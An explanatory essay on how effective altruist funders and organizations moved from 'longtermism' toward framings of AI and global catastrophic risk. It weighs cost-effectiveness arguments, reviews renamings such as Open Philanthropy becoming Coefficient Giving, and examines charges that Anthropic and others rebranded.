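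Lifland's estimates depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Counting only current lives, he put work on AI risk at $375 per life saved and global health at $4,500. For biological risk, he began with a published estimate that implied $104,167 per life, about 23 times the price of the global health charities. The source called that estimate conservative, so Lifland used a figure roughly a hundred times more optimistic and settled on $1,000. That adjustment made preventing pandemics cheaper per life saved than global health, instead of far more expensive. He concluded that the options were roughly equal if future people didn't count, and that anyone who strongly favored work on existential risk might need to care about future people.

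Two comments under his post further weaken the case for a donor who counts only people alive today. One commenter expected at least tens of billions of dollars to go into reducing existential risk over the next few decades, and guessed that a donation on top of that would achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion did. That would move a donor from the top row of the table to the second or third. Another pointed out that people alive today will gradually die, so an estimate of risk over a whole century overstates the risk to them.

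Alexander replied that hardly anyone faces this choice, and that no calculation would affect how normal people choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. His own longtermism came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland thought the simple pitch was somewhat dishonest if it left that feeling out. Another commenter, writing in August 2022 before FTX collapsed, suggested that the real question was how FTX and Bankman-Fried should spend their billions. Donors comparing causes need the calculation, but voters can decide whether to support a safety law without it.

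A government does not need longtermism to justify reducing these risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They proposed a ten-year program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assumed it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for delay. About 80% of the discounted benefit, some $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the program passes the test even if only they are counted.

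Shulman and Thornley's argument is compatible with Lifland's. Worldwide, their program would save at least 5 million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. That is cheap for a government that values a citizen's life at millions of dollars, but expensive for a donor who could buy bed nets instead. An advocate asking a legislature for AI safety funding can therefore leave out the far future, because the argument is complete without it, but one asking a philanthropist to move money from malaria to AI may be relying on it.

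All of this assumes that the right choice is the one with the most expected lives, which many people reject. Rethink Priorities found that contractualists, who hold that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect, should generally help very poor people now, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value. Someone who counts future people equally may not have to put extinction first either. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) challenges the idea that they must, using standard models of population growth. The table likewise leaves out any descendants of the people the charity saves.

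### When the two views recommend different things

Shulman and Thornley list the main ways a longtermist government's policies would differ from those based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It would build refuges, which would save few people now but might save civilization. It would spend far more overall. It would also shift money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics, since Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. They expect these differences to have little effect on total risk, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway and further spending has diminishing returns.

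They also think a strongly longtermist policy would be "democratically unacceptable". To reduce risk by a minuscule amount, it could in principle justify taxing people today heavily and keeping colonies of people permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild it. They want longtermists to persuade citizens instead, and to accept what citizens are willing to pay. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges.

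The two views can differ much more on AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without it, and about 1,400 more if the launch goes well and medicine ends aging. Launching therefore raises their life expectancy if *x*, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. Someone who cares about all the generations that extinction would prevent would find a risk anywhere near that unacceptable.

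The 97% limit depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%. Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for safety to improve over time, often recommend a delay, though usually of less than ten years. Discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on LessWrong, he said he would not argue that the existing-people stance was correct or the one he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who fears an AI apocalypse, still read the paper as a case for acceleration and called that position abhorrent.

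Bostrom's result is close to what MacAskill had feared in 2022, and it is a better reason to keep longtermism in view than anything in the message tests. Anyone who opposes a race to superintelligence purely for the sake of people now alive has to explain why those people shouldn't gamble on it. They can answer that the cure for aging might not arrive, or that a parent shouldn't trade a child's safety for a chance at centuries of life. But "it might kill you and everyone you know" does not settle the matter for someone who expects to die of old age anyway.

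### A grantmaker's case for changing the pitch

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist part of effective altruism (EA), which gave her considerable influence over recruitment. In June 2023 she wrote in *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) that outreach by people focused on existential risk should emphasize that risk and the arrival of transformative technology more, and EA and longtermism less. She presented this as her own hypothesis, not as Open Philanthropy's official position.

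Zabel described colleagues making "increasingly awkward and convoluted rhetorical maneuvers" to keep using "EAs" or "longtermists" for everyone who shared their priorities. She suspected that this drove away capable people who found the ideas too utilitarian or too abstract. She also imagined her colleagues forgetting how they had come to the subject and then being told that existential risks might be imminent. She thought they would recruit help by saying that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group of people were being reckless with technology, rather than by teaching moral philosophy first. This direct appeal was more believable than it would have been ten years earlier, because AI had advanced and COVID-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine.

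Zabel's main counterargument was that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biology who had been drawn in by the "existential risk" message alone, though she noted that this was truer in 2022 than in 2023. A surprisingly large share had come through EA, even allowing for how much effort had gone into recruiting that way. This evidence is hard to interpret because few people had tried recruiting with the existential risk message alone on any scale. She therefore asked for experiments and a "medium-sized reallocation", while keeping the EA route strong.

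One commenter argued that if effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped teaching their principles and simply said that good charities are very effective, they might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Another felt that it could also be dishonest to work out how to persuade people with reasons other than those one finds most compelling. On the other side, a commenter named Vanessa said she had made reducing AI risk her life's mission because otherwise we are all going to die, though she was not a longtermist and wasn't sure she was an effective altruist.

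### Accuracy and reputation

A person can drop the word "longtermism" because it misdescribes what they believe or because it makes a bad impression. A website edit that removes the word does not by itself show which reason applied. The difference matters to anyone who suspects a cover-up, since correcting a misleading label is ordinary good practice, while replacing an accurate label with a more popular one may conceal something.

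Whether it is honest to talk about extinction instead of longtermism depends on the speaker's reasons. Vanessa describes herself more accurately when she does so, but MacAskill would describe himself less accurately, because he is motivated by the interests of future generations. The term "existential risk" can also mislead. Alexander and Zabel used it loosely to mean the danger that everybody dies, and one of Zabel's commenters objected that it isn't very transparent to recruit people by promising to save their families and then tell them that a war killing 90% of humanity is a lesser concern. "Extinction" would be a more accurate word for the danger that everyone dies, or "global catastrophic risk" if the speaker also means such a war.

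Most of the people in this argument were concerned about both accuracy and reputation. Alexander thought the word "longtermism" directed attention to the wrong century, and he also wanted to avoid attacks. In *#1*, the first issue of their newsletter Future Matters, Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarized his worry that longtermism might be a worse brand, though not necessarily a worse philosophy. Concern about reputation therefore predates the FTX scandal, but in early 2022 the fear was that longtermists would sound cold or eccentric, and nobody was yet trying to distance themselves from a fraud.

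What people keep saying after the change is better evidence of their motive than the change itself. Zabel wrote that "EA" and "longtermism" were useful for the specific things they refer to and that people should keep using them there, as one would expect from somebody worried about accuracy. Someone hiding the connection would avoid the words even when asked directly about motives or funders. Zabel first wrote her post as a memo for a retreat in July 2022, when the Future Fund was still making grants, so FTX's collapse did not give her the idea. She published it less than seven months after FTX's bankruptcy, when it could easily look like damage control, and the early draft does not explain why she published it then.

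## The record of renamed programs and organizations

Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy had a new name by the end of September 2023, less than four months after she published her post. The new name contained neither "effective altruism" nor "longtermism". Several other EA-connected funders and organizations changed their names between FTX's collapse and 2026, and a few had done so before the collapse.

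Open Philanthropy made half of the changes in the table below. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and Longview Philanthropy advises large donors. The Legal Priorities Project was a group of legal researchers that began at Harvard. The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants to individuals and young projects, and most of its recent grants were in AI safety. The Cambridge fellowship paid students to spend a summer on research.

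| Date | Old name | New name | Reason given | Did the work change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Near-termism (Open Philanthropy) | Global Health and Wellbeing | The old word suggested indifference to future generations | No |
| December 2022 | CERI Fellowship, Cambridge | ERA, for Existential Risk Alliance | Too many groups with similar acronyms | Not at first; AI only from 2024 |
| By September 2023 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) (Open Philanthropy) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | None | Little sign of it |
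| By autumn 2023 | Longtermism team (Open Philanthropy) | Global Catastrophic Risks team | None | Little sign of it |
| By late 2023 | Creating a better future (Giving What We Can) | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Room for donors with different motives | Longtermist projects stayed eligible |
| November 2023 | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | Longview took full control; nothing about the choice of words | No |
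| Winter 2023–24 | Legal Priorities Project | Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) | Exclusive focus on AI | Yes |
| October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI (Open Philanthropy) | Navigating Transformative AI | People took the funder for an opponent of technology; wider scope | No, though it might broaden |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | More donors, confusion with other bodies, "open" no longer apt | Programs became funds that others can join |
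| 2026 | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund | A new team should earn its own reputation | New managers, narrower remit |

Announcements, team pages and job advertisements are good evidence of when a name changed, what reason the organization gave, and whether the same staff kept funding the same kinds of work, but they can't show reasons the staff kept private. The timing of a name change is weak evidence of whether the collapse of FTX or the release of ChatGPT prompted it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any organization that changed its name in 2023 did so after both events, and either one was a reason to talk less about the far future.

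Most of the changes came with a public explanation, including those that dropped "near-termism", "open" and the initials CERI. But three names had lost the word "longtermism" by the end of 2023, and none of the organizations explained why when they announced the new name. Their silence is consistent with embarrassment about the word, but also with treating team names as routine administration.

### Open Philanthropy

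When Open Philanthropy promoted its co-founder Alexander Berger to co-CEO in 2021, it also renamed his half of the organization, which looked for results that people could verify within their lifetimes, from "near-termist" to "Global Health and Wellbeing". Open Philanthropy explained that the new name described the outcomes the work aimed at, and that "near-termism" gave the false impression that the work placed no value on future generations. The other half, under co-CEO Holden Karnofsky, kept the label "longtermist", which at the time seemed to need no defense.

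The same post described how the two halves judged grants. The global health team asked how much a grant would increase health or wellbeing, in units such as years of life, and expected to recognize results within about ten years. The longtermist team asked how much a grant would raise the chance of a good future that lasted a very long time, and accepted that some of its key premises might stay uncertain for decades. These criteria show what "longtermist" meant to a grantmaker, but the later names omit them. "Global catastrophic risks" describes what the team wants to prevent, but not whose lives the team counts when valuing prevention.

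By September 29, 2023, Open Philanthropy had replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks" in the name of one of its divisions. That day, Open Philanthropy (2023) advertised jobs across its "Global Catastrophic Risks teams" and mentioned in a footnote that the capacity-building team used to be called Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism). The job descriptions added that the whole division was "formerly known as the Longtermism team". Neither the advertisement nor the descriptions gave a date or reason for the changes. They were probably recent, since applicants apparently still needed to be told the old names.

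The work looks much the same under the new headings. In 2023 the division was hiring grantmakers for "EA community building" and "EA university groups", as well as for AI safety and biosecurity. It wanted Washington veterans who applied to run its advocacy on American AI policy to have "significant familiarity with potential existential risks from AI", so the text still used the old vocabulary. The only remark relevant to FTX was that less capital was available for work on catastrophic risk than a year earlier, just as the boom of interest in AI had produced more to fund.

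Zabel's post is the best clue to the motive for the renaming, although she was speaking for herself and wanted to keep "EA" and "longtermism" wherever they were accurate. By that standard, the new name suits the team's grants for bringing people into AI safety but is a rather poor fit for its grants to EA university groups. Open Philanthropy's page for the team described its purpose as increasing "the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events" and gave a total of more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million.

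In October 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed its AI program from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) said openly that reputation was part of the reason. Because most of its AI grants went to reducing risk, some people thought the funder opposed AI, or technological progress in general, although it was also a major funder of scientific research. It wanted room to support work on AI's benefits, too. A footnote gave two lesser reasons, that one should say what one is for rather than what one is against and that the new name was shorter.

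This is the clearest case of a funder changing a name because of its reputation among outsiders, but they thought it disliked technology, which has nothing to do with fraud or eugenics. Almost anyone who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the dangers of AI would get the same reputation, even if they had never heard of effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy said that it was leaving no area of grantmaking, would judge grants as before, and would still spend the vast majority of the money on preventing catastrophes. In a version of the announcement for LessWrong, it added that its view of the chance of losing control of AI had not changed. It still wanted "emergency brake" mechanisms and found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible". It also distinguished its priorities from those of someone who thinks that loss of control overwhelmingly outweighs every other risk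 and benefit. On its own site, Open Philanthropy said only that the risks "could endanger human civilization". The two public versions do not contradict each other, but the one on the official site gives a milder impression.

In another footnote, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it could have described its work on benefits as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but thought a clearer program name would serve its audiences better. That phrase is very close, perhaps unintentionally, to the broader half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, in which humanity survives but permanently falls short of its potential. The program now covers more of what Bostrom meant than it did before, although its name no longer includes the word "risk".

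A month later, Open Philanthropy as a whole became Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the main reason was that it no longer worked for just one couple and wanted to signal that other donors could join. For most of its history it had acted as the staff of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and outsiders treated the two as one. By 2025 it also ran funds that pooled other people's money, including one of more than $125 million to reduce lead poisoning and one of more than $120 million to speed up economic growth. The word "Open" had also stopped fitting. The name dated from 2014, when staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice they dropped as the organization grew.

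The remaining reason was that people confused the organization with better-known ones, which could harm a funder of AI safety with political enemies. In a note to the Effective Altruism Forum, Coefficient Giving said it had met journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI, and potential grantees who thought it was the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network.

Neither account mentions FTX, and the timetable makes a connection fairly unlikely. The question of a new name came up after a new communications director arrived in the summer of 2024. In February 2025 the leaders debated whether to change the name or only refresh the website, and they decided to keep "Open Philanthropy" unless they found a name they loved. That decision suggests they were not desperate to drop the old name. A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient", which is a mathematical multiplier and also combines "co"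 for cooperation with "efficient" for cost-effectiveness.

The reorganization turned programs into funds that outside donors can support separately, so donors' preferences may shift spending somewhat away from what Coefficient Giving would consider ideal. Each fund now has its own set of featured grants in place of one central database, which could make it harder to trace the money as Gebru and Torres did.

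The forum note answered "Nope" to the question of whether the relationship with effective altruism had changed, and added that Coefficient Giving would still fund organizations like the Centre for Effective Altruism. The capacity-building team kept the same members and did the same work, which was now split between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. A student group that had once taken money from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" could by now be dealing with that team under a third heading. Readers of the note did not seem to mind, and mostly argued about whether the name "Coefficient" was too nerdy.

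### Funds for individual donors

By late 2023, Giving What We Can had renamed one of its recommendation areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum complained of a general drift away from longtermism, one of the organization's researchers replied that its own change "really was not based on PR". The researcher said the organization wanted a name that would suit donors who supported the same charities for different reasons. Some wanted to protect future generations, while others thought a catastrophe in the next few decades was likely and preventable enough that working to prevent it was the best way to help people alive today. The organization would still recommend projects that made sense only from a longtermist view.

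The rest of the reply makes this denial believable, although someone managing publicity would have issued the same one. The researcher found longtermism very compelling, was disappointed by the wider retreat from it, and thought the retreat affected which work people chose to do. A publicist would be unlikely to volunteer any of that. The researcher also credited much of the decision to arguments in posts such as Zabel's, which is direct testimony that the debate about whether the case for reducing risk needs longtermism led an organization to change its wording.

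The explanation for renaming the Longtermism Fund is less complete. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, published by Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, offered the fund to "donors looking to support longtermist work". Longview chose the grants, and Giving What We Can wrote the reports and public updates. Giving What We Can later began to assess which funds to recommend. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, listed its role in the fund as a conflict of interest and explained that it had given up that role partway through the assessment. Longview took over completely, and the fund was renamed. Giving What We Can wrote to past donors on November 28, and Townsend stressed that the grantmaking had not materially changed.

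All of this explains why the fund changed hands, but nobody said why the word "longtermism" was removed from its name.

The rest of the vocabulary faded more gradually from later descriptions of the fund. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gave the old name in brackets and still spoke of safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity" and of "existential and catastrophic risks". By 2026, Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* described the fund's subject as "global security risks from emerging technologies", at a web address that still contained "longtermism". A donor who gave in 2022 for the sake of the distant future may well have funded much the same work as one who gave in 2026 out of concern for national security.

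Longview Philanthropy announced in 2026 that it was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors. In the closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, Longview said it was doing so because a public fund needs sustained attention and its own strength lay in advising major donors. The fund had used its new name for most of its existence, so its closure is not evidence against the old name.

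Open Philanthropy and the Longtermism Fund dropped the word "longtermism" at about the same time as Giving What We Can changed its own heading. These three changes were not independent verdicts on longtermist language, because the people who made them belonged to a small professional circle and read the same forum. Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can and Longview were projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures. Open Philanthropy's team page later listed a Michael Townsend, who has the same name as the report's author, among its capacity-building staff.

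The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, kept its name until it closed in 2026. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants the manager had been most excited about had also created legal complications or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds, which had housed the fund, opened a Transformative AI Fund under a new head.

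The manager had considered handing over the old name but decided against it, because the fund's record reflected the judgment of particular people and a different team would have started with a reputation it had not earned. Critics of renaming usually have the opposite worry, that a new name conceals the same people. The new name is also more accurate. The old fund's remit was "broadly longtermist", but for several years it had mostly supported work on AI risk. The old managers were to oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, and the rest would be used to start the new fund.

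### The organization that mentioned FTX

Only the Legal Priorities Project linked its change of direction to FTX in writing. In 2022 it had used the word "longtermism" freely. It held a conference with the University of Hamburg on longtermism and the law, and started a Law & Longtermism Network that reached about 300 members. It also ran a summer institute in Oxford that drew 473 applicants, about 85% of whom had little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

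In its annual report of May 2, 2023, the Legal Priorities Project wrote that since "the FTX crisis" legal academics and policymakers had become "less receptive to work explicitly focusing on longtermism". This made it harder to establish longtermism as a subject in law, which had been one of the project's aims. The project's staff spoke to policymakers regularly and had little reason to invent a finding that would be unwelcome to their many longtermist readers. The report is therefore some of the best evidence that the scandal damaged the reputation of the term "longtermism" among professionals. However, it gives no figures or examples, so readers cannot tell how many conversations the claim is based on.

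The project also listed FTX as one of five developments that called for new priorities. It now expected transformative AI much sooner. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led lawyers and officials to take AI seriously. Researchers were beginning to agree on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. The project also thought it had largely made its case for the legal protection of future generations and expected further research on that to achieve less. Each of these four would have pushed the group towards AI, or at least away from general work on the far future, even without Bankman-Fried's fraud.

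In the spring of 2023, the project announced a "greater focus on existential risk" at the expense of broad longtermism. People who had noticed the damage to "longtermism" thus treated "existential risk" as the safer term, which counts against the view that FTX spoiled the whole vocabulary at once. They had not given up on "longtermism" entirely, since the same report included plans for another summer institute to introduce students to "legal longtermism".

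The new name came at least half a year later. Dated posts collected in EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* show the group still publishing through the Legal Priorities Project's website on November 28, 2023, and posting as LawAI by February 7, 2024. The February post advertised a summer fellowship, and the wording had changed again since the previous year's advertisement. In Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), fellows would study how the law can help to "mitigate existential risks from artificial intelligence". In 2024, LawAI wanted people who would address "risks from transformative artificial intelligence". The 2024 advertisement mentioned the former name but did not explain the new one.

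LawAI has since written, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, that its founders explored problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and decided to work on nothing else. Its work did shift from research on biological risk and the rights of future generations to American AI policy, the European Union's AI Act, and proposals such as AI systems that follow the law. But the account leaves out longtermism, the FTX crisis, and the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School where, according to the EA Forum's entry, the idea for the project originated.

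The 2023 report indicates that FTX played a part in LawAI's change of name, but LawAI's website gives no sign of it. The absence of FTX from other organizations' explanations is therefore weak evidence that it played no part in their decisions. Organizations tend to describe their past as a series of positive choices, and they are more likely to mention a hostile audience in a report to supporters than on a public page.

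### Names that kept the old words

Some organizations adopted "long-term" and dropped "effective altruism" well before FTX collapsed. In 2020 the Foundational Research Institute, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk and stopped using the Effective Altruism Foundation brand. One reader welcomed the change as a step toward EA and longtermism developing as separate movements that could attract newcomers independently. People had reasons to distance themselves from the EA name before the FTX scandal, and a similar move in 2023 might have had similar reasons.

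The Cambridge fellowship changed its name about a month after FTX's bankruptcy and still chose one containing "existential risk". *Announcing ERA* (nandini, 2022) appeared on December 13, 2022, as the fellowship was leaving its parent, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). The organizers were tired of explaining how they differed from CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. They chose "Existential Risk Alliance" because its initials were short and had pleasant associations. Replying to a reader who regretted the loss of "Cambridge", ERA added that the new name would also let it run the program elsewhere. CERI continued under its old name as a student group.

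The organizers may have begun planning before the collapse, but they could have changed the wording at any time before the announcement. They evidently did not think a month of headlines about Bankman-Fried had made "existential risk" a bad label for a new organization. In July 2023, *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023) still gave their mission as growing the field of existential risk research.

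The full name later dropped out of use, apparently without an announcement like the one in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a grant of £661,720 to the "Existential Risk Alliance (now ERA)" and notes that Open Philanthropy had funded the fellowship in March 2022 under its earlier name. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* records a further £809,000 for a version of the program that focused on advanced AI.

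By then the fellowship had dropped its work on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In 2024 a former manager asked why, and was told that Cambridge had an exceptional concentration of AI researchers and that earlier AI fellows had gone on to successful careers. The former manager was unconvinced, because the AI fellows had been more senior to start with. A program that deals only with AI has less reason to use "existential risk" in its title, whatever its organizers think of the term. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research center at the same university that works on the full range of such risks, still had its full name.

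## Charges that the new names were a rebrand

A hostile newsletter writer, in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, traced the money behind a fellowship for journalists who cover AI to a "grantmaking machine recently rebranded as Coefficient Giving". "Rebranded" is accurate as a description, since Open Philanthropy hired a naming agency and announced its new name. It becomes an accusation when a critic means that the new name hides the same people, money and aims.

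Critics were accusing longtermists of managing their image before FTX fell. In *Selling "longtermism"*, a September Salon article, Torres (2022) wrote that marketing, PR and brand management were crucial to MacAskill and his movement. The complaint then was that longtermists were promoting the term too hard. A year later, some longtermists had stopped using it, which also looked suspicious.

### Four claims in one

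The rebrand charge bundles together four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same funders | The same donors pay before and after the change | Most of the money comes from donors with no earlier link |
| Same people | The staff and trustees largely overlap | Most of them came from elsewhere |
| Same aims | The organization makes the same choices for the same reasons | It does things the old aims would have ruled out |
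| Intent to conceal | Private messages about hiding the link, or false answers to direct questions | The organization gives its old name and answers plainly |

The first three claims are true of most renamed organizations. A bank that changes its name keeps its branches and owners and continues to lend money. These claims still matter because they help someone who distrusted the old organization decide whether to distrust the new one. But only the fourth is an accusation of bad faith, and critics often offer evidence for the first three as if it proved the fourth.

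The first three claims describe Coefficient Giving fairly well, but the fourth describes it badly. It kept its staff, its main donors and most of its priorities, and said so on the Effective Altruism Forum. Longview dropped the word "longtermism" from its fund's name without explaining why, which leaves more room for suspicion.

Intent is hard to establish, because people can have honest reasons to avoid a label. A commenter on the forum post *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* compared admitting to being an effective altruist with an Episcopalian saying they are Christian to someone who knows only Mormons. The statement is true but gives the listener the wrong idea. That is a decent excuse for not raising the subject, but a weaker one for someone who gets a direct question from a journalist and could add a sentence of explanation.

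### Anthropic and the "outdated term"

Anthropic never had an EA name to drop, so its case concerns what its leaders said about the movement. In a March 2025 Wired profile of the company by Steven Levy, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

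Two days later, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) contrasted these remarks with a list of the company's ties to the movement. Three of EA's largest funders had been early investors: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Dario had also shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, while advising Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later led.

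The list by burner2 also included the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can exercise significant control over Anthropic. One of its members, Zach Robinson, ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director at GiveWell, and a third, Kanika Bahl, ran a charity that GiveWell had long funded. On the company's aims, burner2 cited the co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity and the first of Anthropic's stated values, which is about maximizing good outcomes for humanity "in the long run".

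Some of these ties are thin. Bahl is only a grantee, running a charity that GiveWell funds, and many people who have never heard of MacAskill want humanity to do well in the long run. The evidence about investors and senior staff is much harder to dismiss, and more has emerged since. Fortune (February 2025) had already reported that Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January without announcing it, though he had updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed the hire. That November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Carlsmith had been one of the people looking for a better term before MacAskill proposed "longtermism".

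burner2 made a narrower complaint than the rebrand charge. The Amodeis were free not to call themselves effective altruists, and Anthropic had no need to present itself as an EA organization. What burner2 thought dishonest was to suggest that the ties were weak, when someone could simply have said that many people at the company were motivated by EA principles. The evasion made burner2 trust Anthropic less to be honest later, when more would be at stake.

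Several readers defended the company. One pointed out that the two women's quoted remarks came to 44 words, in an article that also described the early investors' links to EA, and argued that in this context they correctly clarified that Anthropic was not an "EA company". A critic answered that a reader who knew nothing else would picture a company like Google, where you might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

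An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist gave probably the best-informed reply. The employee called the company "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large firm but vastly less so than actual EA organizations. In the employee's view, the quotations were misleading on their own, but journalists also look for the most damning sentence, and the forum was being a little uncharitable. The employee still wished that Anthropic were less evasive, and noted that much of the strongest opposition to the company came from people associated with EA. That opposition gives Anthropic's leaders a reason unrelated to FTX to keep their distance from EA.

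Another commenter thought Amodei was probably telling the truth when she said she didn't identify with the terminology. But the commenter found it hard to believe that she was no expert, given her marriage and a 2017 wedding page that described the couple as excited about effective altruism. The commenter also found "outdated" an odd description of a movement whose institutions, including two founded by her husband, were still running. Some readers thought quoting the wedding page was unfair, and it may have been, but the page is decent evidence that she knew the subject well.

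burner2 was right on the narrow point. Amodei's answer gave an impression of distance that the company's investors, trustees and staff contradict. It is much weaker evidence of a plan to conceal the ties, because burner2 could assemble most of the list from public material such as pledge numbers, a podcast interview and the company's own values. The same problem affects Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, who wrote in Spiked that EA's influence had been "kept well hidden" until a newspaper profile of Askell that February. Wired had described the ties eleven months earlier.

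Amodei later gave Time a better answer, comparing the company's leaders to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. Another forum user, anormative, put the two answers side by side in *anormative's quick takes* and called the change notable. One reader dismissed both as reputation management after FTX. Another guessed that the company had to drop the first answer because people laughed at it so much, but also thought the second was more accurate.

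Time also reported that the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the EA label. If so, they had no public EA identity to discard after Bankman-Fried's arrest, and "rebrand" is the wrong word for what they did. They played down their connection to EA, which is a lesser fault.

Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, made the connection matter more. That month, Fortune's article on the company's share structure reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock. It therefore matters who the trustees are. The filing also set out the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges do not commit them to EA causes, but both critics and effective altruists expect some of the money to go to such causes.

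In 2025, a reader of burner2's post guessed that equity held by people sympathetic to EA might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more, and another commenter saw the problem. If a movement expects that much money from one company, outsiders have reason to discount what its members propose about that company and its rivals. Members would have the same conflict of interest if they all stopped using the words "effective altruism".

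### The opposite charge

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argued in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that the movement's leaders had cared about AI from the start and had used global poverty as a respectable front. People who say "rebrand" today usually mean the reverse, that AI safety is the front and effective altruism is behind it.

Her evidence is better than most in this dispute because it consists of dated remarks by the people involved. In 2011 an influential member of the movement told a high-school student that a new careers organization was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". When asked in 2018 about a fundraising group he worked with, Jonas Vollmer said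 that the group put long-term causes first but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Jan Kulveit, who joined the movement in 2016, wrote that its communication somewhat resembled that of a conspiracy or a church, in that people encountered different ideas the deeper they went.

These remarks show that some influential people advised leading with poverty and saying little about AI, but they do not establish Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. In two of her quotations from MacAskill, both from 2012, he only describes newcomers who started with poverty and later found the arguments about existential risk convincing. She also quotes a 2019 guide that advised EA organizers to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports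 that Coefficient Giving spent about $150 million on global health and development in 2025, which would be unlikely if that work were only a front.

If the old tactic was to keep quiet about AI, the recent renamings reversed it. The program name "Navigating Transformative AI" includes the subject that Alexander wanted to keep in the background. But someone who has read the old quotations may reasonably reply that the same people are still choosing whatever words work best. The main damage from the 2011 and 2015 remarks is that they make later changes of wording harder to take at face value.

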